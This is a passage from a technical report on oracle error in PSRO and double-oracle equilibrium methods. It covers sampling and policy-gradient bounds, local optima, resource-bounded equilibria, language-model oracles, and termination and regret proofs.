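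Instead of summing over all the opponent's moves and chance events, we can sample them. A situation is everything the responder has seen and done so far. We assume there are S situations with A actions in each, at most H decisions per game, payoffs between 0 and 1, and a simulator that can start from any situation. The simulator must draw the opponent's policy and hidden cards with the correct probabilities given that situation, which is possible in principle because a PSRO run stores all the opponent policies.

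We again work backwards. For each action, we sample n transitions to the responder's next situation or to the end of the game, and average the values already estimated there. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of bounded samples can be from its expected value. With n = ln(2SA/p)/(2η²), all the averages are within η of their expected values with probability at least 1 − p. The errors can accumulate over H decisions, both in the value of the chosen actions and in the value of the best ones, so the resulting policy has an oracle error of at most 2Hη. Setting η = ε/(2H) gives a total of

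2SAH² ln(2SA/p) / ε²

sampled transitions.

For 20 situations, 3 actions, 4 decisions, ε = 0.05 and a 1% chance of failure, the bound is about 7.2 million. With a billion situations instead of 20, it is about 10¹⁵. The bound is useful because a user knows every number in it, but it requires visiting every situation many times, which is impossible in the games deep reinforcement learning is meant for.

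### Policy-gradient bounds

Policy-gradient methods adjust a policy's parameters in the direction that raises its expected reward. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) gives some of the most detailed guarantees for them. In its setting, later rewards are discounted by a factor γ per step, giving an effective horizon of H = 1/(1 − γ). Each reward is between 0 and 1, so the total discounted reward is at most H.

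One of their results covers policies with a separate parameter for every state and action. For these policies, natural policy gradient, a variant of policy gradient that rescales each update, comes within ε of the optimum after at most 2H²/ε updates, however many states there are. With H = 100, it comes within 1 point of the best possible total after at most 20,000 updates. But each update uses exact gradients, which require the exact value of every action in every state, and the bound doesn't include the work of finding those values.

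For policies such as neural networks, Agarwal and colleagues analyse a version that estimates its updates from samples. In each update it fits a linear function to the advantages, meaning how much better each action is than the policy's average in that state. The function's inputs are the gradients of the policy's log-probabilities. If we take the best response as the comparison policy, the theorem bounds the expected oracle error of the best policy found in T updates by

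WH√(2β ln A / T) + √(κ · e_stat · H³) + H√e_transfer.

The first term is the optimisation error, which shrinks as training continues. W limits the size of each update, and β bounds how sharply the policy's log-probabilities can curve as its parameters change. This is a problem for deep networks, which may have no finite β because the bound must hold for every parameter setting.

The second term depends on sampling error, e_stat, and coverage, κ. e_stat is the extra squared error from fitting the advantages to finitely many samples, and more samples reduce it. κ measures how much larger an error can be in the situations the best response visits than in those from which training starts. It is the largest factor by which the mean square of any linear function of the inputs can increase from the starting situations to the visited ones. κ can be infinite if training never tries the moves that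 lead to strategy 3 in a game like the earlier three-strategy example.

The third term is the approximation error. Even with unlimited samples, the best linear fit may not match the true advantages. The mean squared error that remains, again averaged over the situations the best response visits, is e_transfer. With H = 20, a typical error of 0.05 in the advantages adds 1 to the bound, out of a maximum total of 20.

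To calculate κ or e_transfer exactly, we would need to know which states the best response visits, and anyone who knew that wouldn't need the bound. When the features are fixed, Agarwal and colleagues show that we can use them alone to construct a starting distribution for which κ is at most the number of features. In a deep network, the network's own gradients take the place of fixed features. They number in the millions and change with every update, so the construction doesn't carry over. It also doesn't help with e_transfer, which depends on the true advantages as well.

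Another version of the theorem, for policies with fixed features, replaces the transfer error with the fitting error on the training distribution. A user could estimate the fitting error from fresh games, but the theorem multiplies it by the largest ratio between how often the best response visits a situation and how often training starts there. PSRO normally starts every episode at the beginning of the game, so the ratio is infinite if the best response visits any other situation. If training started equally often from all S situations, the ratio would be at most S (or S times the number of actions, depending on how we count). That bound is known, but it is useless when S is large.

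With a separate parameter for every state and action, the transfer error is zero, and κ is at most S if starts are spread equally over all state–action pairs. We can then evaluate the whole bound, which requires on the order of S⁵A⁵H¹⁷/ε⁶ samples, ignoring constants and logarithms. The direct calculation above therefore takes far less computation for a game of that size.

### Flat learning curves and repeated runs

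A response can be far from optimal even when its reward has stopped rising, which people often take as a sign that it is good enough. Agarwal and colleagues construct an example with H + 2 states in a line and four actions, only one of which leads towards the single reward at the far end. If H = 600 and a policy chooses that action with a probability below 1/4 in every state, the gradient of its expected reward is smaller than 10⁻⁷¹, yet the policy earns at least 75 points less than the optimum.

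A learner using sampled games would almost certainly see no reward at all, and its learning curve would stay flat at zero. The problem is not inherently hard. Agarwal and colleagues point out that algorithms designed to explore systematically solve it with a polynomial number of samples. They also prove that, for policies with a separate parameter for every state and action, a small gradient does imply a nearly optimal policy if training covers the states an optimal policy visits. So a flat curve would be good evidence if we could establish coverage, which is again the quantity we don't know. (A policy can also stop improving at a local optimum, which the next section discusses.)

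Retraining with different random seeds doesn't solve this. In the example, every run that starts with a low probability of moving forward gives the same flat curve. Runs of the same algorithm share a network design and a way of exploring, so they tend to miss the same strategies.

Disagreement between seeds is more informative because it gives a lower bound on the weaker policy's oracle error ε. If one policy earns 0.30 against the mixture and another earns 0.42, the first has an error of at least 0.12. If both earn 0.42, the comparison shows no error in either, and ε could still be any value the payoff range allows.

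Repeated training runs can bound the chance that the training procedure finds a better response. If ten independent runs all fail to beat the current response, we can say with 95% confidence that each run's chance of beating it is below about 26%, because at 26% ten failures in a row would happen only about 5% of the time. This bound applies only to this training procedure with this budget, and a different procedure could still find a much better response.

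### Calibration on small games

We can also run the learned oracle on a game small enough for exact search, calculate ε for each response, vary the training budget, and see which kinds of opponent mixture the oracle responds to poorly. This is a good way to find programming errors and missing capabilities. In the rock-paper-scissors example, comparing a memoryless oracle with the exact response would reveal the problem after two throws.

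The measured ε applies only to the game and mixtures used in the test. No general theorem extends it to a larger game, and the bounds above suggest it will change, because a longer horizon multiplies errors and a larger game is harder to cover. In the chain example with H = 3, a policy that chooses uniformly at random among its four actions reaches the last state by the shortest route with probability 1/256, so learning should be easy. With H = 30, the probability is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹, so an oracle that passes every test on the small version could fail completely on the larger one.

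Calibrating on several sizes of a game is more informative than calibrating on one. Li and colleagues use a suite of 18 games that includes the bidding card game Goofspiel with four and five cards, and Liar's Dice with five- and six-sided dice. Exact best responses are available for all 18, so the suite would suit this purpose. If ε rises steadily as the game grows, there is little reason to assume it will be small in a much larger game. If ε stays low, the user has some evidence that the oracle handles this kind of game, but still has no value of ε to put into the two-sided bound.

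An easy game can become difficult when it is repeated. In a single throw of rock-paper-scissors, an oracle can find the best response by trying all three moves. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested standard PSRO as a baseline on matches of 1,000 throws, using a recurrent network, which has memory, as the oracle and tuning its training settings. After 20 rounds of PSRO, the final mixture lost an average of 423 points per match to whichever of 43 hand-written bots did best against it. Choosing uniformly at random on every throw would have lost nothing on average. We can't attribute the whole loss to oracle error, because 20 rounds may be too few even with exact responses, but testing the oracle on the single-throw game would not have revealed the problem.

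### Language models as oracles

Hennes and colleagues compared that baseline with a language-model oracle. The model receives the rules of the game and the code, or a description, of the opponent's policies, and writes a response as a Python program. They tested three ways of searching. In the simplest, the model writes one program and the loop accepts it. In the second, which they call linear refinement, the model revises a losing program up to ten times and stops once the program no longer loses on average. The third uses AlphaEvolve, a system that repeatedly uses a language model to modify many programs and keeps those that score well.

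The stopping rule for linear refinement is a weak test of whether a program is a best response. These games are symmetric, so the restricted equilibrium has a payoff of 0, and a program that breaks even has a measured gain of 0. A copy of any policy the mixture already uses would pass. When the revisions succeed, the rule prevents the loop from adding a losing program, but it doesn't require the program to achieve the largest gain.

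The table gives the most that any bot in a fixed set won per match against the final mixture. In Leduc poker, a match is 100 hands, and the set has three bots: one that always calls, one that folds whenever it can, and one that plays a near-equilibrium strategy for a single hand. The language models worked from descriptions of the opponents.

| Oracle | Rock-paper-scissors, 1,000 throws | Leduc poker, 100 hands |
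|---|---|---|
| Language model, single attempt | 66.7 | 19.6 |
| Language model, linear refinement | 31.6 | 9.8 |
| Language model, AlphaEvolve | 25.2 | 4.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 423.2 | 58.4 |

More search gave lower losses in both games, although the ranges for the two stronger language-model oracles overlap in rock-paper-scissors. Hennes and colleagues call this measure within-population exploitability. Because the bots are only a small part of the full game's strategies, it is a lower bound on one player's true gain and puts no upper bound on ε. Both players use the same mixture, so exploitability summed over both players is at least twice as large. In Leduc, the near-equilibrium bot always won the most. That bot plays safely and doesn't adapt to its opponent's weaknesses, so a true best response might win far more than 4.4.

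*Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery* (Ke, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to optimisation problems such as packing items into bins. Its method, ASRO, sets up a game between programs that solve instances and programs that generate difficult ones. The payoff is the solver's average gap, meaning how much worse its solutions are than a reference value, as a fraction of that value. The oracle keeps a set of candidate programs, has a language model modify them for a fixed number of rounds, and returns the best one. After the first call, it starts from programs found earlier, so successive calls may miss the same better responses.

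Ke and colleagues track convergence with the sum of the gains found by the two oracles, which they call approximate NashConv. This sum, g_row + g_col in this report's notation, is the lower end of the two-sided bound. It falls when the mixtures improve, but also when the oracles get worse at finding responses.

In bin packing, as in the capture-the-flag game, the payoff limits how much one player, here the solver, could gain, however poor the oracle is. The reference value is either a proven optimum or a lower bound on the number of bins, so a new solver can't bring the gap below zero. The real limit may be tighter, because the solver must place each item before seeing the next. No similar argument limits how much a new instance generator could gain.

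*COvolve* (Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write both control policies and the environments that test them, including mazes and driving scenarios. In each round, the model proposes K modified programs for each side and the method keeps the best. New environments respond to the current mixture of policies, but each new policy responds only to the latest environment. A policy could therefore be optimal for that environment and still be a poor response to a mixture of environments. To apply the two-sided bound, a user would have to score the policy against the mixture.

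Sygkounas and colleagues call the chosen policy an approximate best response without saying how close the approximation is. They compute a mixture of policies that does as well as possible in the worst case, but only among the environments generated so far. Choosing the best of K candidates also puts no upper limit on what a different program could achieve.

Li and colleagues avoid this problem because their language model writes only the mixing rule and their oracle is exact, so a badly written rule has high measured exploitability. In the other three methods, the final mixture can look stronger than it is if the language model fails to find a better program.

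## What the loop reaches when responses are only local optima

Gradient-based training changes a policy in small steps meant to raise its payoff. It often ends at a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves, even if a very different policy would earn much more. If the oracles work this way and their error has no known bound, a finished PSRO run shows only that neither player's training procedure found an improvement on the final mixtures. Oliehoek, van der Pol and colleagues (2017), in *GANGs*, call this outcome a resource-bounded equilibrium. A different or stronger search may still find a policy that beats the mixtures badly.

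### A better peak across a valley

Suppose row's policy has a single parameter θ, and against column's current mixture y it earns

u(θ, y) = 0.125θ³ − 0.15θ² − 0.01875θ⁴.

The slope of this curve is 0.075θ(θ − 1)(4 − θ), which is zero at three points:

| θ | Payoff against y | Position on the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | lower peak |
| 1 | −0.04 | bottom of the valley |
| 4 | 0.8 | higher peak |

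Row's population contains only the policy θ = 0, so the restricted value is 0. Gradient ascent with small steps ends at θ = 0 from any start below 1 and at θ = 4 from any start above 1. If training starts at 0.5, where the slope is about −0.07, θ falls towards 0, and longer training only brings it closer. The oracle returns θ = 0 with a measured gain of 0. If column's oracle also finds no improvement, the loop stops and reports no gain, although row could gain 0.8 by switching to θ = 4.

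The valley disappears if row can mix. Playing θ = 4 with probability p and θ = 0 otherwise earns 0.8p, so moving even a little probability to θ = 4 helps. Oliehoek, Savani and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Local Nash Equilibria for Adversarial Networks*, a revised version of the 2017 paper, point out that in every finite game, a pair of mixed strategies is a true equilibrium if neither player can gain by slightly changing their own probabilities. But row can move probability to θ = 4 only once that policy is in its population, and the oracle has to find it first.

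### Resource-bounded equilibria

Oliehoek and colleagues were studying generative adversarial networks, or GANs. In a GAN, one network (the generator) produces fake data and another (the classifier) tries to tell it from real data. They treat this as a zero-sum game in which each pure strategy is a network with particular weights. Since they expected even ε-best responses to be out of reach, they defined equilibrium by what the players can compute:

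- A player's **computable set** contains the strategies that its procedure can compute as a best response with the resources it has.
- A **resource-bounded best response** to an opponent's mixture is a strategy in the computable set that earns at least as much against that mixture as any other strategy in the set.
- A **resource-bounded equilibrium** is a pair of mixtures that survives one test. Each player applies its procedure once to the opponent's mixture, and neither obtains a strategy that earns more than its current mixture.

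The computable set allows for any kind of failure, including local optima and training that runs out of time. If the procedure finds ε-best responses, a resource-bounded equilibrium is also an ε-equilibrium, as in the earlier bound with known ε.

The second definition is strict because it uses the same computable set for every opponent mixture. Suppose row's oracle would reach θ = 4 against some other mixture but returns θ = 0 against y. Then θ = 4 is in the computable set, so θ = 0 is not a resource-bounded best response to y. Ordinary gradient training can easily produce this outcome.

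Many oracles also use random starting weights, so two calls with the same input can return different policies. Oliehoek and colleagues define the computable set as everything the procedure might return, but still test with a single call. If a call has a 1% chance of reaching θ = 4, the pair in the example passes the test 99% of the time. Whether the pair counts as a resource-bounded equilibrium then depends on luck, so a claim that it does should include the number of calls and how many of them found a gain.

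A larger computable set does not always lead to a safer equilibrium. In the earlier three-strategy game, suppose both players start with strategy 1:

| Strategies each oracle can compute | Where the loop stops | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | both play strategy 1 | 2 |
| 1 and 2 | both play strategy 2 | 4 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | both play strategy 3 (among others) | 0 |

All three outcomes are resource-bounded equilibria, but exploitability doubles from the first oracle to the second. Oliehoek and colleagues claim only that more computation *can* improve the solution, and this game shows why a stronger claim would need a limit on ε.

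### Parallel Nash Memory

Oliehoek and colleagues use the Parallel Nash Memory algorithm to find a resource-bounded equilibrium. Oliehoek, de Jong and Vlassis developed it in *The Parallel Nash Memory for Asymmetric Games* (2006) for coevolutionary algorithms, which simultaneously search for strategies and for opponents to test them. It extends the earlier Nash Memory method to games in which the two players have different roles.

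The version for networks follows the steps of double oracle, with resource-bounded best responses in place of exact ones. It stops when

g_row + g_col ≤ 0,

where g_row and g_col are the measured gains. The proof that it stops at a resource-bounded equilibrium assumes that every policy in the mixtures came from the players' own procedures and is therefore in their computable sets. A resource-bounded best response earns at least as much as any of these policies, so neither gain can be negative. If the sum is at most zero, both gains must be zero.

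A trained response can have a negative gain. If the row player's gain is 0.3 and the column player's is −0.4, the sum is −0.1 and the loop stops, even though the row player has just found a better policy. Checking the two gains separately avoids this error.

The proof that the algorithm stops relies on computers storing weights with finite precision, which makes the number of possible networks finite. The generators in the experiments had 92 parameters each. At 32 bits per parameter, there are 2²⁹⁴⁴ possible settings, or about 10⁸⁸⁶, so the proof gives no useful limit on running time.

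Oliehoek and colleagues describe the convergence as monotonic, meaning roughly that each round makes the mixtures secure against more of the opponent's strategies. As with double oracle, the worst-case payoff can still fall from one round to the next.

Oliehoek and colleagues used random starting weights in their experiments, so a single failed search didn't end the run. They discarded responses that gained nothing and continued for a fixed number of rounds. The final mixtures are therefore only approximate resource-bounded equilibria, and the researchers describe them that way.

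### What the experiments found

The real data in these experiments were points from nine or sixteen clusters, arranged in a grid, in rings or at random. Ordinary GANs often ignore some of the clusters, a failure known as mode collapse. Oliehoek and colleagues compared Parallel Nash Memory with an ordinary GAN and with MGAN, a method that trains several generators together.

The mixtures from Parallel Nash Memory produced points in every cluster but didn't fully cover each one. The ordinary GAN missed some clusters, and MGAN missed one of nine when the layout was random. On that layout, the Parallel Nash Memory solution used 1,463 parameters, compared with 7,653 for the ordinary GAN and about 310,000 for MGAN. Near the real data, its classifiers gave scores of around 0.5, the theoretical value at an equilibrium, where the classifier can't distinguish real data from fake.

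Oliehoek and colleagues then trained new networks to attack the finished solutions and added up what the attacking generator and classifier earned. In the main comparison, the two attackers together had 453 parameters, about three times as many as one generator and one classifier from the Parallel Nash Memory populations. Longer runs of Parallel Nash Memory tended to produce solutions that were less exploitable by this measure. The attackers' total earnings against its solution stayed close to zero even when the attackers were large, while small attackers beat the ordinary GAN.

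This is good evidence that the ordinary GAN was far from equilibrium, because the attackers found improvements. The near-zero result is weaker evidence because the measure is, as Oliehoek and colleagues describe it, a lower bound. It can be negative if the attackers do worse than the networks they are meant to replace. Oliehoek and colleagues interpret a negative value as robustness only to attacks that use no more resources than theirs did.

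Oliehoek and colleagues' pictures of individual attacks show that the attacking generators reliably found a high-scoring area against the ordinary GAN's classifier. Some also found one against the classifiers from Parallel Nash Memory, but others got stuck at a local optimum. Part of the difference in measured exploitability may therefore come from the mixture being harder to search against, rather than from attackers having less to gain. Oliehoek and colleagues recommend using the same attack resources whenever comparing two solutions, but the same resources can leave a larger oracle error against one solution than against the other.

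### Games with no equilibrium for limited players

In *On the Non-Existence of Nash Equilibrium in Games with Resource-Bounded Players*, Halpern, Pass and Reichman (2015) prove that some zero-sum games have no pair of strategies that neither player can improve with any feasible amount of computation, meaning polynomial time in the game's size n. We therefore can't always define success as reaching such a pair. The proof assumes that strong one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but very hard to reverse, and much of cryptography relies on them.

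In their game, both players receive the same list of about log₂ n puzzles and try to solve as many as they can. To solve a puzzle, a player must find an input for which a one-way function produces a given output. Puzzle i has about nⁱ possible inputs. For n = 1,024, there are ten puzzles. The first has 1,024 possible inputs, the second about a million and the third about a billion.

A program with a fixed polynomial time limit can reliably solve only a fixed number of puzzles, however large n becomes. Once n is large enough, the list contains another puzzle, which a slower but still polynomial program can solve by trying every input. Each player can therefore always improve by switching to a slower program. Halpern and colleagues compare this to a game in which whoever names the larger integer wins. For any ε, they can construct a version that lacks even an ε-equilibrium. With unlimited time,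 both players solve every puzzle, which is an equilibrium. The published version, *On the existence of Nash Equilibrium in games with resource-bounded players* (2019), adds that with arbitrary programs every game sequence of the kind it studies has an ε-equilibrium.

A fixed time limit doesn't always guarantee an equilibrium. In a second game, each player has T computing steps. The players first play matching pennies, in which each shows a bit and one wins if the bits match, the other if they differ. They then print as many characters as their remaining steps allow, and whoever prints more earns a bonus point. Matching pennies has an equilibrium only if the players randomise, but generating a random bit takes a step. A player who randomises can do at least as well at pennies with some fixed bit and use the saved step to print another character. If neither randomises, the loser at pennies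 can win by changing its bit. So this game has no equilibrium either.

These theorems don't contradict the earlier definition of a resource-bounded equilibrium. If each player has a fixed, finite computable set and mixing over it takes no computation, the game limited to those sets is an ordinary finite zero-sum game, so it has an equilibrium. The puzzle game has no such fixed set because the players can always choose a slower program, and in the pennies game mixing does take computation. PSRO mixes by drawing one policy at the start of a game, which takes almost no computation, so the puzzle game is the more relevant warning.

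A reported PSRO result therefore has to include the training budget. "Neither player improved after 10,000 GPU-hours of training per response" can be true and checkable, though the same claim may be false for 20,000 hours. "Neither player could improve with any feasible training" may be impossible to satisfy. The theorems don't show that poker or Stratego leads to the same kind of arms race. The games in the proofs are artificial, and their players do the hard computation during play, whereas a trained network of fixed size does limited computation per move.

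Even when computationally limited players have an equilibrium, it may not protect them against a stronger opponent. Halpern and colleagues describe a version of their game with a single puzzle that no polynomial-time program can solve with more than negligible probability. A player earns 1 if it alone solves the puzzle, −1 if only its opponent does, and 0 otherwise. If both guess at random, neither can improve noticeably in polynomial time, so random guessing is an equilibrium for polynomial-time players. With unlimited time, either player could solve the puzzle and gain almost 1, so exploitability in the unrestricted game is close to 2, the highest value these payoffs allow.

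### Why blind spots repeat

A PSRO run usually calls the same training code in every round, so if the code can't find a response in one round, it probably won't find it in the next. In the one-parameter example, a warm start (beginning each training run from an earlier policy) would start θ at 0 every time. If column's mixture changes a little, the lower peak may move slightly, and training will follow it without crossing the valley. The warm start saves computation, but it also means that the rounds aren't independent searches for a better policy.

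The network's architecture can make a response impossible to find from any starting point, as with the memoryless rock-paper-scissors player described earlier.

Reward shaping, which adds extra rewards or penalties to guide training, can change which policy looks best. Suppose the training code subtracts 0.25 for each unit θ is away from 0, to discourage extreme behaviour. The policy θ = 4 then scores 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, while θ = 0 still scores 0, so even an exhaustive search would return θ = 0. Some kinds of shaping provably leave the best policy unchanged, but they can still affect which peak training reaches.

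One fault recurred round after round in the GAN experiments. The classifier trained only on real points and the generator's current fakes, so little in its training pushed it to label the empty space elsewhere as fake. It often gave high scores to long, narrow beams running through the real data and far beyond it. The generator could then move its fakes to another part of the empty space, and the next classifier would make a similar mistake somewhere else. Oliehoek and colleagues added fake points spread evenly over a box around all the data, and the runs converged much faster. The classifier was then responding to a slightly different game, so its gain has to be measured with the original payoff.

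The generator's learning rate also changed the responses. An exact best response to a fixed classifier puts every fake point where the score is highest. With a lower learning rate, the generators covered more of each cluster but also placed some points outside the clusters. A user who wants realistic data may prefer these weaker responses, but they are less suitable for measuring how much the generator could gain.

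The opponent's training doesn't correct a blind spot either. If row never finds θ = 4, column never trains against it and has no reason to lower its payoff. A blind spot can still disappear by chance as column's mixture changes. If the bottom of the valley moved from 1 to 0.4, training from θ = 0.5 would climb to the higher peak. But this can only happen while the loop is running, and people usually stop it when the measured gain is zero for both players.

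### What restarts can show

The obvious remedy for a bad starting point is to train many times from different random ones. If each restart independently has a 1% chance of reaching the higher peak, the chance that 300 restarts all miss it is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049,

or about 5%. This sounds reassuring, but in practice nobody knows the 1%. It depends on where the peaks are and on how the code chooses its starting points.

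In the one-parameter example, we can work it out. Suppose the code draws the starting value of θ from a normal distribution with mean 0. A run reaches the higher peak if it starts above 1, so everything depends on the distribution's standard deviation:

| Standard deviation of starting values | Chance that one restart succeeds | Chance that all 300 miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | practically zero |
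| 0.43 | 1% | 5% |
| 0.3 | 0.04% | 88% |
| 0.2 | 0.00003% | 99.99% |

Reducing the standard deviation from 0.43 to 0.3 turns a search that usually succeeds into one that usually fails. With a real network, the user can't see the curve and doesn't know which row of the table applies.

After 300 failed restarts, we can say with 95% confidence that the chance of success per restart is below about 1%. A better response may still exist. If the chance were 0.1%, all 300 restarts would miss it 74% of the time, and finding it with 95% probability would take about 3,000 restarts. The calculation also requires independent restarts, so 300 runs with different random seeds but the same warm start don't qualify. If the network can't represent the better response, every restart will fail.

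## Which errors build up over iterations and which do not

Oracle errors from earlier rounds of a PSRO run do not build up, because the bound on exploitability depends only on the responses to the final mixtures. A poor early response may mean the run needs more rounds, but it can't make the bound wrong. For methods that return an average of everything they have played, however, the guarantees include the oracle errors from the whole run.

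### Only the last responses enter the bound

The upper limit in the two-sided bound is the sum of the measured gains and oracle errors of the responses to the final mixtures x and y. It does not depend on how the policies in x and y entered the populations. Similarly, the proof of Lemma 2 in *Online Double Oracle*, by Dinh and colleagues, uses only the oracle calls from the round in which the loop stops.

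Suppose two PSRO runs last 50 rounds each and end with a measured gain of 0.01 for each player. The table gives each player's oracle error:

| | Error in rounds 1–49 | Error in round 50 | Bound on exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Run B | 0.01 | 0.50 | 1.02 |

Run A has about 25 times as much oracle error in total, but its bound is far lower.

Real runs rarely look like run A, because the same training code tends to have the same blind spots in every round. The last error is then about as large as the earlier ones. Even so, a blind spot that lowers a best response's payoff by 0.1 adds the same 0.1 per player to the bound after 500 rounds as after one.

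Poor policies stay in the population and take up space in the payoff table, but the solver can give them zero probability. Adding policies can't raise the lowest exploitability that mixtures over the populations can achieve. Errors in the payoff table can do more lasting damage, because the final mixtures may rely on entries from early rounds.

The bound covers only the mixtures that the last responses were trained against. If a program adds those responses, solves the restricted game once more and returns the new mixtures, it needs new responses for a new bound. In the three-strategy game, for example, adding the exact responses and solving again raised exploitability from 2 to 4. (Anytime methods, which the next section covers, try to prevent such increases.)

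### Why the loop ends with any oracle

With a stopping threshold δ, the loop ends in any finite game however poor the oracles are, as we saw earlier.

The same is true for many games with infinitely many strategies. The published proofs for such games assume exact best responses, so we give our own derivation, which assumes exact payoffs and exact restricted equilibria but nothing about the oracles.

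1. As before, a response r with a measured gain above δ earns over δ more against y than any policy s already in row's population.
2. Since y is a mixture, that difference is an average over column's policies. Against at least one of them, r must earn over δ more than s.
3. Define the distance between two row policies as the largest difference in their payoffs against any one column strategy. Then r is more than δ away from every earlier policy in row's population.
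4. If the strategy sets are compact and the payoffs are continuous, only finitely many policies can all be more than δ apart. (For strategies described by finitely many numbers, a compact set is one that is bounded and includes its boundary.)

Let N_row and N_col be the largest numbers of policies that can be this far apart. Each round that doesn't end the loop has a measured gain above δ for at least one player. Each player's starting policy takes one of the available places, so there can be at most

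N_row + N_col − 2

such rounds. The oracle error ε doesn't appear in this formula.

Neural policies usually meet the conditions if their weights stay within fixed limits, their action probabilities change continuously with the weights, and the game has a maximum length. The argument fails without compactness. For example, suppose two players each name an integer and whoever names the larger one wins a point. Each new response can be one higher than the last, so its measured gain is always 1 and the loop never ends.

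For a game with few parameters, the cap on rounds can be small enough to be useful. In the earlier continuous game on the interval from −1 to 1, the payoff changes by at most 11 per unit of row's number and 10 per unit of column's. With δ = 0.05, row's policies must be more than 0.05/11, or about 0.0045, apart. The interval fits at most 440 such policies for row and 400 for column, so at most 838 rounds can come before the final one.

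With a large network, the cap is too large to be useful. Suppose each of P weights lies between −1 and 1, and changing all of them by at most z changes the payoff by at most 11z. By the same reasoning, that player could have up to 440^P policies, which is about 10²⁴³ for the 92-parameter generators in the earlier GAN experiments. Halving δ would multiply this number by 2⁹².

In *Double Oracle Algorithm for Computing Equilibria in Continuous Games*, Adam and colleagues prove termination for the same class of games in another way. They suppose that the loop runs forever and choose a subsequence of rounds in which the mixtures and responses converge. The proof then has two parts:

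- The responses join the populations, so in the limit they can't beat the restricted equilibrium. The measured gains in these rounds therefore shrink to zero or below.
- Since each response is a best response, no other strategy can beat the limiting mixtures either, so they form an equilibrium of the full game.

Only the second part needs exact responses, so the first would also show that a loop with a poor oracle ends, although it gives no upper bound on the number of rounds. *Multiple Oracle Algorithm to Solve Continuous Games* (2021) extends the result of Adam and colleagues to more players and explicitly assumes that every oracle finds a global optimum.

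### Exponentially many rounds with exact responses

In *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, Zhang and Sandholm construct small games in which double oracle needs a very large number of rounds even though every response is exact. A large upper bound on the number of rounds wouldn't prove this, because every run might finish much sooner.

The main example is the bigger-number game. Each player picks a whole number from 0 to n − 1. Equal numbers score 0. Otherwise the player with the bigger number wins 2 points if the numbers differ by exactly one, and 1 point if they differ by more. The only equilibrium is for both players to pick n − 1.

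If both players start with 0, the best response is 1, which wins 2 points, while any larger number wins only 1. Both populations then contain 0 and 1, and the restricted equilibrium is for both to play 1. The best response to that is 2, and the loop has to add every number in turn. In every round before the last, each player could gain 2, so exploitability stays at 4, the highest value these payoffs allow.

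Zhang and Sandholm turn this into a small game with a huge number of strategies by having the players write their numbers in binary, one digit at a time, without seeing each other's digits. The game needs only a few states per digit, because it just has to track who is ahead and whether the difference could still be exactly one. With 30 digits, each player has about a billion numbers to choose from. If the starting numbers are random, both fall in the lower half about a quarter of the time, and the loop then takes more than 500 million rounds.

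No tie-breaking rule can help here, because the restricted equilibrium and the best responses are unique in every round. The other examples with small equilibria do need unlucky choices:

| Game | Pure strategies needed at equilibrium | What must go badly | Still exponential if responses must gain a minimum amount? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bigger number, hidden digits | 1 per player | nothing beyond a random start | yes |
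| Bigger number wins 1 point, players see the state | 1 per player | choice among best responses | yes |
| One move in one of k random situations, players see which | 2 per player | start, restricted equilibria and best responses | no |

In the second game, any larger number is a best response to the current one. An oracle that picks the next number up takes exponentially many rounds, but one that picks the largest number finishes almost immediately.

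In the third game, the column player keeps switching to new strategies that earn it nothing extra, while the row player's possible gain stays at 2/k for at least 2^(k−1) rounds. Zhang and Sandholm note that a loop avoids this problem if it adds only responses with some minimum gain. They leave open whether a game in which both players see the state can take exponentially many rounds without unlucky tie-breaking.

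A threshold can also help when an exact equilibrium must mix a huge number of strategies. Suppose row picks a string of k bits and column tries to guess it. Row scores 1 if the guess is wrong and −1 if it is right. An exact equilibrium must cover all 2^k strings, but once both populations contain the same t strings, row gains only 2/t by adding another. With δ = 0.05, the loop can stop when t reaches 40, after about 80 rounds, however long the strings are.

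An inexact response can also shorten a run. In the bigger-number game, suppose both oracles return n − 1 as the response to 0, when the best response is 1. Each response wins 1 point instead of 2, so the oracle error is 1, but the next restricted equilibrium is already an equilibrium of the full game. So we can't predict the length of a run from the size of its oracle errors.

These are worst cases. Zhang and Sandholm report that double oracle typically reaches strong play within tens or hundreds of rounds, even in very large games. They also mention two variants, sequence-form and extensive-form double oracle, whose number of rounds grows at most polynomially with the size of the game tree.

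### Averages carry the errors with them

In online double oracle, each player keeps a weight for every policy in its population and plays the policies in proportion to their weights. After each round, the player multiplies each weight by e^(−η × loss), where η is the learning rate, so policies with lower losses gain weight. The oracle responds to the opponent's average play since the population last changed. When it finds a new response, the weights are reset to equal values and a new period begins, which Dinh and colleagues call a window. The method returns each player's average mixture over all T rounds.

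The regret bound given earlier, √(k ln k / 2T) + ε for a final population of k policies, is Theorem 6 in Dinh and colleagues. It assumes losses between 0 and 1. The proof shows how ε enters:

1. In a window of L rounds with i policies, the weights keep the player's total regret against the best policy in its population to at most √(L ln i / 2).
2. The oracle's response to the opponent's average play is already in the population, since otherwise a new window would have begun. The response is within ε of the best, so no strategy in the full game could have saved more than a further εL.
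3. The best fixed strategy for the whole run can't do better than choosing the best strategy separately for each window. The sum of the window bounds is therefore also a bound on regret over the run. The ε terms add up to εT, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the sum of the other terms to √(Tk ln k / 2).

Dividing by T gives the theorem. Step 2 fails for the round that triggers a new window, because the response in that round isn't yet in the population. Each such round adds at most 1 to the total regret, so the correction is at most (k − 1)/T. The bound in step 1 also needs a learning rate suited to the window's length, which is unknown when the window begins. Guessing a length and restarting with a longer one when necessary increases this part of the bound by a constant factor.

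We can extend the theorem to oracle errors that change during the run. If the error is εᵢ in a window of Lᵢ rounds, the total contribution is the sum of εᵢLᵢ. Dividing by T gives ε̄, the average error weighted by window length. A large error therefore matters little in a short window but can dominate the average in a long one.

Theorem 6 allows only one player to have approximate responses. With two such players, their regrets add. Let x̄ and ȳ be the average mixtures, ū the average payoff to row over the run, and R_row and R_col the total regrets. By the definition of regret, no fixed strategy would have earned row more than ū + R_row/T on average, so max u(i, ȳ) is at most that amount. Likewise, min u(x̄, j) is at least ū − R_col/T. Subtracting gives

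exploitability ≤ (R_row + R_col)/T.

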